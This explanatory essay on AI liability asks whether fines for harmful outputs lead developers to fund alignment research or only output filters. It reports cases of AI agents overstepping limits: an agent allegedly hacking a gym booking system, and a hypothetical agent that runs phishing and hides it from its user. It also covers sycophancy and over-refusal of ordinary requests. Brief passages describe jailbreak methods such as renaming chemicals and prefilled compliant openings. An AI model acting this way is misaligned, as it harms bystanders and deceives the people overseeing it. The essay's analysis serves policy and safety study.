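# Do monetary penalties for harmful AI outputs lead developers to invest in alignment?

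## What are the penalties, and what would count as investing in alignment?

Regulators, state attorneys general and injured people increasingly demand money from AI developers when a model produces something harmful, partly to make developers take more care. Whether these demands also make the models behave better depends on how developers respond.

Suppose a man taking sleeping tablets asks a chatbot whether he can have a few drinks, and mentions that he has been looking forward to them all week. The chatbot says a few drinks should be fine. He ends up in intensive care and sues the developer, which has to decide what to change.

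The chatbot's reply is a harmful output, meaning a single text, image or action by a model that injures someone or breaks the law. A monetary penalty is any payment the developer must make because of such an output, whether a regulator's fine, a civil penalty, damages or a settlement.

### Where a developer can intervene

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency. Then they train it on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other models give to its own answers. This training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores are the training objective, and they can reward behaviour that nobody meant to reward. If graders tend to prefer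 answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. In the drinks example, we assume that sycophancy caused the bad advice.

The trained model then goes into a product, with features, filters and rules about who may use it. So the developer could step in at several points, and the options run roughly from shallow to deep:

1. Remove the feature. The chatbot stops discussing medicines at all.
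2. Restrict access. The company shuts out users under 18, or users in one state, or users who don't pay.
3. Add an output filter, a separate program or rule that blocks or replaces a model's output without changing the model. This one might look for a sedative and alcohol in the same answer and show a warning instead.
4. Use refusal training, which means training the model to decline certain kinds of request. The model itself has now changed, though perhaps only in how it handles questions about pills and drink.
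5. Change the training data or the grading, so that answers which give way to the user's hopes score badly on any subject.
6. Do alignment research: work on why models misbehave and on training or testing methods that correct the cause across many situations. Here it would mean finding out how grading produces sycophancy, how to measure it before release, and how to train it away without making the model contrary.

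Output suppression is any measure that stops particular outputs without correcting their cause, such as feature removal, access rules, filters and blanket refusals. It often leads to over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a nurse who asks which sedatives interact with alcohol gets a warning instead of an answer. A similar but older problem on social media is overblocking, in which a platform removes lawful content to avoid a penalty.

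### Telling alignment from filtering

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and dispositions match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Filtering cannot supply alignment in those situations, because a filter works from a description or examples of bad output that somebody has already thought of. Filtering works well for blocking instructions for making a nerve agent, because a developer can list the chemicals and steps in advance and check each answer before the user sees it.

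Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an incident in Australia in which a user asked his AI agent, a model that can act on websites and accounts, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. There was no forbidden text to catch, and many of the steps, such as opening a page or sending a request to a server, would have looked like an agent's ordinary work. A rule against tampering with gym bookings would not protect restaurants or outpatient clinics, because the fault was the agent's readiness to reach its goal by means that hardly anyone would have approved.

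The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives a higher-stakes hypothetical in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), in which a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent chooses phishing emails and identity theft, and hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice.

A response to a penalty therefore counts as investment in alignment if it changes the model's behaviour in cases that were never penalised. In the sleeping tablets example, a tester could ask the repaired model whether to put their savings into their brother-in-law's restaurant, making it plain which answer they hope for. If the model has become franker about the restaurant, the developer has addressed the cause. If it still gushes about the restaurant but now refuses to discuss sedatives, the developer has only suppressed the penalised behaviour.

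To pass the test, a change in behaviour on unpenalised cases has to bring the model closer to what its developers and users intend. A blanket refusal also changes behaviour in those cases, as the nurse found, but it doesn't pass. A company that spent a year working on sycophancy without success would still seem to have invested in alignment, so where the evidence is about spending, the test should be what change the work was aiming at. The name of a method is a poor guide to whether the work counts, because refusal training sometimes improves a model's judgement on neighbouring requests, while a new grading scheme can turn out to have fixed only one topic.

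For some harms, a filter is the right response. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in every instance, and no ordinary user has a good reason to receive it, so over-refusal does little harm. A developer can also add a filter in days, while research may take years, and people would be getting hurt in the meantime. Filters also help when the user is the source of the danger, because a model that faithfully follows the intentions of someone who wants a nerve agent won't protect his victims. However, a filter sits outside the model, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filter. In the sleeping-tablet case, a sensible developer would add a filter that week and then look for the cause. A penalty may or may not lead developers to take that second step.

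### How the money is demanded

The European Union has two relevant laws, and neither is designed to penalize individual harmful outputs. Under the AI Act, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave it false or incomplete information, ignored a measure it had requested, or denied it access to a model for evaluation. It must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made under codes of practice. A chatbot's advice about sleeping tablets could prompt an investigation, but the fine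 would be for the provider's breach of duty.

The other law is the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines and carries fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", which put it in the Act's stricter tier for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first AI chatbot in that tier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI must assess and mitigate systemic risks by January 2027, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

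It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT this covers, because the designation rests on its search function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the chatbot's conversations remain largely uncovered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but that label comes with safe harbour, which means a company is not liable for content its users uploaded, and a chatbot's answers are hard to describe as somebody else's content. The Act also makes OpenAI assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the chat function is one.

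Britain's Online Safety Act has the highest maximum penalty of the three, at 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the Act does not currently cover standalone chatbots that converse with one user at a time. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing this gap, announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the culture and media department (DCMS).

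American states come closer to punishing outputs themselves. Their attorneys general can ask a court for civil penalties, which a company pays to the state without a criminal conviction. Some use general consumer-protection law, as eight states did when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, and a few states have separate laws for developers of the most advanced models. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that Alex Bores, a legislator who supported the bill, argued for it by citing Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT.

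The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature. They include outputs that promote or facilitate self-harm, encourage a child to keep the conversations secret, or suggest that the chatbot is human. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's gains from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

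The bill does not define a violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted. If each offending conversation were one violation, 40,000 conversations would cost up to $1 billion. If a badly designed feature were one violation, the penalty would be at most $25,000, too little to matter to a large company. A developer's decisions should depend on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, but nobody can yet estimate either number for New York.

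Flattery and sycophancy are also on New York's list. Sycophancy is a general disposition of the model, of the kind alignment research tries to correct. But the ban lifts once the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult, so a company can comply by checking ages and leave the model sycophantic toward adults. The law's vague wording may also push companies toward age checks, because a company that can't tell what is prohibited has some reason to keep minors out altogether. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

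The man with the sleeping tablets would take the remaining route and sue for damages, as plaintiffs in about a dozen cases against OpenAI have done. A court can order the developer to compensate him for his loss and sometimes to pay punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish and deter. If the two sides settle instead, the developer pays an agreed sum and no court rules on what it did wrong.

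What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the liability standard. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doubts American judges would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least where the judges consider the technology useful to society. Without strict liability, the plaintiff would have to show a failing in the developer's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Weil expects courts to keep that inquiry narrow, asking whether the company used well-established alignment techniques rather than whether it should have built such a system at all. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive makes claims over defective software easier from December 2026.

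As first introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would also have let injured users sue for actual and punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves, courts would have had to presume that it contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. The legislature dropped both provisions and left enforcement to the attorney general.

### Who pays

Several parties can be involved when a model causes an injury: the developer that trained it, the cloud company that hosts it, the deployer that builds it into a product, and the user who gave the instruction. Article 101 of the AI Act fines the provider of the model. New York penalizes the "operator", whoever provides the chatbot to the user. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but if a start-up licenses a model from an unaffiliated developer and sells it as a companion app, the start-up is the operator.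 The first version of the New York bill would have let injured users sue the chatbot's developer too.

This choice matters a good deal for alignment. The start-up can add a filter or an age check, but it usually has little power to retrain the underlying model. It may also be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes, so liability doesn't fully deter it. New York's law addresses one version of that problem by making affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

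SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, goes further. It would make the developer pay without requiring the victim to identify a precaution the developer had missed. The victim would have to show that the system's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In the phishing example, the cost would fall on the only party able to change how the model pursues its goals. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, also told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though she would give hosts and deployers a share where their own choices contributed to the harm. Open models are a harder case because the developer may not know who is running its model or what they have changed.

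## What does deterrence theory predict a developer will do?

The economic theory of deterrence assumes a firm that cares only about money and can estimate what its accidents will cost it. Such a firm takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than it saves in expected penalties. Neither assumption quite fits an AI developer, which may also care about its users and has few past cases to estimate from. Still, the theory identifies which features of a penalty should change a developer's decision.

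### How likely and how large

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary. On this view, offences fall when punishment becomes more likely or more severe.

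For someone who is neutral about risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance of paying $10 million deters as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $100 million. The $100 million threat works better on people who dislike risk and worse on people who enjoy it. Becker cited early studies of seven serious crimes in which the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. In his framework, this implies that criminals like risk. It's unclear whether companies do too, but a manager who expects to leave before any lawsuit concludes might well act like someone who does.

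Suppose a developer's chatbot causes 100 incidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year would halve the number of incidents, preventing $50 million of harm, so it is worth taking. If the developer is penalized for only one incident in ten, and pays $1 million each time, its expected penalties are $10 million a year. The precaution would save it only $5 million in penalties, so the developer declines it. If the developer instead pays $10 million for each penalized incident, its expected penalties are $100 million a year. The precaution would then save it $50 million, so the developer takes it.

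The higher penalty is ten times the harm, which makes up for the nine incidents in ten that cost the developer nothing. In general, if an act does harm h and the offender pays with probability p, a penalty of h/p makes the expected penalty equal to the harm, since p × h/p = h. The factor 1/p is called the multiplier. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

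Any penalty above $4 million per punished incident would have made this precaution profitable for the developer. The full $10 million would also lead the developer to take more expensive precautions, spending up to $50 million a year to halve the incidents, which is what halving them is worth to the victims.

The multiplier is hard to apply when p is small. If a developer pays for one incident in a thousand, the formula gives a $1 billion penalty for $1 million of harm, which may exceed a statutory cap or what the developer owns. Polinsky and Shavell also note that heavy sanctions may make juries less willing to find against a defendant and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection.

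That second problem could be serious for AI, because much of the evidence about what a model did is on the developer's own computers. Suppose the developer in the example could spend $6 million a year on making incidents harder to trace, perhaps by keeping fewer logs, and that this reduced the share of incidents it pays for from one in ten to one in forty. At $10 million per punished incident, its expected penalties would fall from $100 million to $25 million. The real precaution would then save only $12.5 million, so the developer would respond to the large penalty by keeping worse records instead of making the model safer.

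### When should damages exceed the harm?

The same reasoning gives a test for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allow another possible use, which is to take away gains from malicious acts. They say their test is in tension with existing law, which emphasises how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is.

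The man with the sleeping tablets has a hospital record and probably a transcript, and he knows whose chatbot he asked. If nearly everyone in his position would sue and win, ordinary damages would be enough to deter the developer, however shocking the chatbot's reply. If a chatbot instead flatters thousands of people into slightly worse investments, most of them will blame the market or themselves. In theory, damages should then be multiplied many times over, but hardly any of these cases will reach a judge, and a judge who does see one will have little idea how likely a harmed user is to sue and win.

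Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages against companies punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often pay instead of the culpable employees. This objection is stronger against punishment than against deterrence, because shareholders who lose money have a reason to press managers to reduce accidents.

### Strict liability and negligence

How much care a developer takes should also depend on what the victim has to prove. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100 and the injurer can choose among three levels of care. Under negligence, the court in this example treats moderate care as reasonable, so an injurer who takes at least that much pays no damages.

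| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Injurer's total cost under strict liability | Injurer's total cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is the cheapest choice for the developer under both rules. It is also the best choice for society, because going from moderate to high care costs 3 and reduces expected loss by only 2. In this simple case, then, both rules lead to the same level of care, contrary to the common intuition that strict liability must produce more.

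Strict liability and negligence produce the same result only if the court has a good deal of information. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it also has to establish how careful the injurer was and should have been, which requires knowing what each precaution costs and how well it works.

Courts can also barely observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, to use Shavell's example. A negligence standard can't include a habit that nobody can verify, so drivers have too little legal reason to keep it up. A strictly liable driver pays for the resulting accidents, so has the right incentive. Similarly, a court can check whether an AI developer ran a particular safety test before release, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the engineers investigated a puzzling result or explained it away.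 Much of the work of understanding a model's behaviour is similarly hard to verify.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the formal version and adds that the liability rule affects how much of a product is sold. A strictly liable firm must include in its price the losses from accidents that happen despite its care. If the numbers in the table applied to each unit sold, the price would include 13 for care and accidents under strict liability, but only 3 under negligence. The product of a firm that avoids negligence is therefore too cheap under the negligence rule, so people buy too much of it and more accidents happen, even though each unit is as safe as it should be.

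Shavell shows that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was, the firm may take more than reasonable care to leave itself a margin. If courts set the standard too low and firms know it, firms will take only the care the standard requires. A vague negligence rule could therefore lead developers to take either more or less care than a precise one would, depending on which mistakes they expect courts to make.

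### Precautions that do not exist yet

Shavell's table takes the available precautions as given. Alignment research, if it succeeds, adds a row.

Suppose research could yield a method that costs 4 a year to use and reduces the chance of an accident to 2%. The expected loss would be 2 a year and the total cost 6. A strictly liable firm currently bears 13 a year, so the method would save it 7 a year. Even if the research had only a one-in-five chance of success, the firm should be willing to pay up to 1.4 for each year it could expect to use the method.

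Under negligence, the same firm currently spends 3 a year on moderate care and pays no damages. Adopting the method would raise its costs to 4. If the firm publishes the discovery, courts may decide that reasonable care now includes it, and the firm will have to spend the 4. By contrast, a method that achieved moderate care for 1 instead of 3 would save the firm 2. So under a perfectly applied negligence rule, a firm gains from research that makes compliance cheaper but has little to gain from research that makes accidents rarer.

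The result is less stark in practice, because a firm unsure of the standard may value a better method as extra protection. Even under strict liability, where every developer pays for all the harm it causes, we should expect too little shared research. If five developers could use the method, it would be worth 35 a year to them together, but the one that paid for the research counts only its own 7, unless it can charge the others.

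The problem gets worse if courts define reasonable care by industry custom. *Torts and Innovation*, an essay on accident law, argues that this taxes innovators and subsidises firms that use conventional technology. Courts presume negligence when a defendant has departed from its industry's safety customs, and the defendant must rebut that presumption. After an accident, a developer that had replaced the usual pre-release tests with something it believed was better would have to defend that choice, while a developer that had run the usual tests could point to its rivals' practice. If every developer therefore copies the others, the custom improves slowly.

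American courts can hold a company liable even when it follows industry custom. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a useful device. But radios already existed and were cheap, and it's much harder to argue that a developer should have used a training method nobody had invented.

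A related defence lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that its product was "state of the art". Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should ‘State of the Art’ Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, find that the effect on safety depends on whether courts take the term to mean customary practice or technological advancement. If customary practice is the standard, a developer need only keep up with its competitors, whereas a standard based on technological advancement means that one company's better method can make the others look careless, giving them some reason to adopt it.

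### Developer or professional: a model of AI errors

Most of this theory predates language models and involves only one injurer. With AI, two parties can often prevent the harm, and *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses how liability affects both. A hallucination is a confident, plausible but false answer. In the paper's model, an AI firm sells a tool to a professional, such as a doctor, who must choose between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as an operation. The operation benefits the doctor, but in bad circumstances it injures the patient and may damage the doctor's reputation.

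The tool recommends a course of action. Its accuracy is the probability that it is working from sound information. If it is, the recommendation is correct; otherwise, the recommendation is a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations but misses others. The firm can invest in raising accuracy above a publicly known baseline, for instance with better data or more testing, but the doctor can't see whether it has. The economists compare three rules.

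Under operator liability, the doctor pays the whole cost of the patient's injury and so has the right incentive to check. But the firm invests nothing, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that the customer can't observe.

Under developer liability, the firm pays if the doctor followed its tool's bad recommendation. The firm then invests in accuracy if it expects doctors to use the tool, and how much it invests depends on whether they check the recommendations. In one of the paper's illustrations, the harm is 20, the chance of bad circumstances is 30%, and checking catches 80% of hallucinations. Under the paper's formula, each unit of extra accuracy is then worth 3 to the firm if the doctor doesn't check, but only 0.6 if the doctor does, because checking would have caught most of the hallucinations anyway. A doctor who is better at catching hallucinations can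 therefore lead the firm to choose a less accurate tool.

Developer liability also distorts the doctor's behaviour. A doctor with little reputation at stake will follow a favourable recommendation without checking it, because the developer will pay for any harm. One with a lot at stake may check more than is worthwhile or avoid the risky course altogether.

Under the remaining rule, conditional developer liability, the firm pays if the doctor checked, and otherwise the doctor pays. This rule produces more checking than the others, but some of that checking serves only to shift liability to the firm. It can also leave the firm with no reason to invest, because if the baseline technology is good enough, the doctor won't check and the firm will escape liability.

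The best liability rule changes as the technology improves. Operator liability can be the better rule only at intermediate levels of baseline accuracy, where it prompts operators to do checking they would otherwise skip. Above some level of accuracy, developer liability is always better, because checking no longer adds much and only the developer can make the tool more reliable. This result supports putting more of the cost on developers as models improve, at least for this sort of error.

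Much of the result depends on doctors being unable to observe the tool's accuracy. If they could, they would pay more for a better tool, and De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability would then produce the right amount of both investment and checking. Shavell similarly concludes that firms selling ordinary products take proper care even without liability when customers can see how risky each firm's product is. Credible published test results might therefore give developers some of the incentive that a penalty would.

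The paper contains no data on what developers do. It represents accuracy as one number, so it doesn't distinguish a fact-checking filter from a deeper improvement to the model. It is better evidence about who should pay than about what kind of work penalties would lead developers to do.

### Do penalties deter real companies?

The evidence from outside technology is mixed, and the encouraging results come mostly from pollution control. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, as mills responded to fines on other mills. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

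Their later paper, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), found that fines also led many mills already within their legal limits to reduce pollution further, partly because discharges fluctuate and a mill needs a margin to avoid violations. The fines therefore improved conduct that nobody had penalised. But the mills had to measure and report their discharges regularly, so the regulator knew what it was counting and could easily find violations, whereas very few harmful AI outputs come to light that reliably.

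Research on corporate crime offers less support for the simple theory. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of several kinds of legal and regulatory intervention. They found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions alone, and more promising results where authorities combined measures such as inspections and penalties. However, the theory itself predicts little deterrence where detection is rare or penalties are small.

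A fine can even increase the conduct it was meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten day-care centres in Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the next few weeks to almost twice its earlier level, and it remained at that level after the centres abolished the fine.

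One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known how seriously the centre would take lateness until it set the fine at $3. The second explanation seems to apply more easily to companies. Some operators may be cautious because nobody yet knows what a violation of New York's chatbot law will cost. If the first case ends in a $25,000 payment, they will learn that they can afford the next one.

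Economists accept that a fine can work as a price. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model it is meant to, because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes will go ahead only when its gain exceeds that harm. The danger is a fine set far below the harm, particularly if it also replaces some reluctance that had already been restraining people.

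## Why might a penalty on outputs buy filters rather than research?

Suppose a legislature sets penalties so that a developer expects to pay, in total, for all the harm its model does. The cheapest way for the developer to reduce those penalties may still leave the model largely unchanged.

### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the narrow skills the tests covered.

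In the economists' model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the strain of the job depends only on the total attention given. Moving an hour from an unmeasured task to a measured one therefore adds no strain and earns the worker more. If the school pays more for test scores, teachers may well work longer hours, but they will also take hours away from everything else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example, in which a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and will split them however the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this owner should offer no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus, however small, would lead the builder to spend every hour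 on speed.

For an AI developer, the measured task is reducing the number of penalised outputs, while making the model behave well where nobody will complain goes unmeasured. Research into the causes of bad behaviour may achieve both, while a filter achieves only the first but usually costs far less. So a developer that starts paying penalties has a reason to move engineers from research to filtering.

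The analogy is loose. A teacher has only so many hours, but a company can hire people, so it can spend more on filters without spending less on research. When it is in a hurry, though, it has to use its existing staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launching Fable 5, one of its Claude models, the company transferred staff from various teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It didn't say which teams they came from.

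Few people would want to apply the builder example fully and abolish penalties, because injured people need compensation and some developers would take less care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs differently, so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and another gets the rest on steadier pay. A developer could similarly give its alignment researchers a budget that doesn't shrink when penalties rise. But the penalty falls on the whole company, and the managers who want to reduce it also decide whether to cut that budget.

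### Speed, rivals and complaints

Filters also take effect quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. By the end of the month, it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls.

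This was an order rather than a fine, and Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Still, the company lost its newest product for more than two weeks, and it responded with a filter aimed at the reported behaviour, which it acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It could not have expected a serious alignment project started on 12 June to produce results by the 30th.

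Research also helps competitors, because researchers publish papers and change employers, so a developer can't easily keep a new method to itself. Filtering techniques spread too, and Anthropic has published its own in some detail. But much of the work on a filter is tuning it to one company's products and rules, which helps rivals little.

Developers also pay mostly for harms that somebody recognises and complains about, such as the advice about sleeping tablets. The man's complaint will probably include a transcript and an explanation of what was wrong with the advice, which is close to a specification for a filter. The complaint would be much less useful to an engineer who wanted to know why the model gave the advice.

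### A filter against a research programme

Suppose a developer's model produces 800 recognisable harmful outputs a year, and the expected penalty for each is $100,000. The developer then expects to pay $80 million a year in penalties.

A filter would cost $5 million a year and stop 90% of these outputs. The developer would save $72 million in penalties and still pay $8 million for the remaining 80 outputs.

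The developer could also spend $100 million on a research programme with a 30% chance of success. If it succeeded, it would remove 80% of the failures, including 80% of those that get past the filter. Without a filter, success would save $64 million a year, so the expected saving is 0.3 × $64 million, or $19.2 million a year. With the filter already running, success would save 80% of the remaining $8 million, or $6.4 million, so the expected saving falls to $1.92 million a year.

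In a direct comparison, the filter would be a better investment than research in the first year. Once installed, it also reduces the return on research by nine-tenths, because it has already removed nine-tenths of the penalties that research could have prevented.

One year is too short to judge research, since a good method might keep working for later models. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, an expected saving of $19.2 million a year indefinitely is worth $192 million today, so the programme would be a good investment if there were no filter. With the filter, the same calculation gives only $19.2 million. If new training techniques made the method obsolete after five years, the savings would be worth about $73 million even without a filter, which is less than the programme cost.

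Over-refusal can make the research worth funding. Suppose the filter blocks so many harmless requests that the developer loses $40 million a year in business. The filter is still worth having, because it saves $72 million and costs $45 million in all. But the developer is losing $53 million a year: $5 million on running the filter, $40 million in lost business and $8 million in remaining penalties. If the research succeeded, the developer could switch the filter off and pay $16 million in penalties instead, saving $37 million a year. The expected saving is $11.1 million a year, mostly from removing the filter, which is just enough for the research to pay for itself.

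But the developer could improve the filter, which is cheaper. If the improvement cut the lost business by 85%, to $6 million, the developer would keep the filter even after successful research, and the return on research would fall back to $1.92 million a year.

Anthropic's handling of biology queries suggests that developers will try filters first. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It knew this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results. In August it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

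New kinds of harm also strengthen the case for research. Suppose half of the 800 outputs are of unforeseen kinds that the filter misses but the research would address. The filter then saves only $36 million, and the expected saving from research with the filter in place is about $10.6 million a year. With these figures and no lost customers, a long-lasting method is worth paying for if the filter catches less than about 48% of the penalised outputs.

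| Assumptions | Expected yearly saving from research | Value today if the saving lasts for good |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $19.2m | $192m |
| Filter stops 90% of the outputs | $1.92m | $19.2m |
| The same filter also loses $40m a year in business | $11.1m | $111m |
| An improved filter loses $6m a year in business | $1.92m | $19.2m |
| Filter misses the half of the outputs that are of new kinds | $10.6m | $106m |

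The last column needs to exceed $100 million for the programme to pay.

None of this counts harm that nobody recognises, which is the teachers' problem again. Suppose the model also does $25,000 of damage to each of 8,000 people a year who never trace it to the chatbot. The research would prevent an expected $48 million of that damage a year, but the developer would save nothing by preventing it.

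Raising the penalty would only partly solve this problem. At $1 million per output, research would save an expected $19.2 million a year even with the filter in place, enough to justify it in the long run. But the developer would also pay $80 million a year for the 80 outputs that get past the filter, and it would probably look for a second filter before funding the research.

### What a filter does and doesn't change

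Many of the filters that developers now rely on are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an early version at Anthropic:

1. The developer writes rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is fine, for example, but helping someone purify restricted ones is not.
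2. A language model turns the rules into a large collection of sample requests and replies. Software then multiplies these by translating them, rewording them and adding known tricks for getting round safeguards.
3. The developer trains one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. The reply classifier learns to predict, from the beginning of a reply, whether the whole of it will be harmful.
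4. When the chatbot is in use, this classifier updates its prediction with every token, which is a word or piece of a word, and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

To deal with a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new samples and retrains.

Filtering works well. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. That version added 23.7% to the computing power needed and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The next version added about 1% to the computing power needed and refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on that version, reports that it uses a fortieth of the computing power of the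 team's baseline classifier. As filters become cheaper and more precise, it becomes harder to justify research on cost.

Improving a filter doesn't change the model behind it. In one attack on the first version of Anthropic's filter, testers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so its reply looked innocent to a classifier that read only the reply. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the request and reply together, and successful attacks fell by more than half. This was a sensible repair, but it didn't make the model less likely to comply with such requests.

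Refusal training does change the model, but sometimes only slightly. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training could produce apparent refusals by changing mainly the first few tokens of a reply. The model becomes much more likely to open with an apology, which makes it likely to continue with a refusal. Someone who can supply a different opening, such as "Sure, here are the steps", may therefore get the model to comply.

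*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this weakness to a model's tendency to stay consistent with the text it has already written. Once a model has begun a refusal or a harmful answer, it tends to continue in the same way. The paper proposes training models to recover at any point in a reply when they recognise harm.

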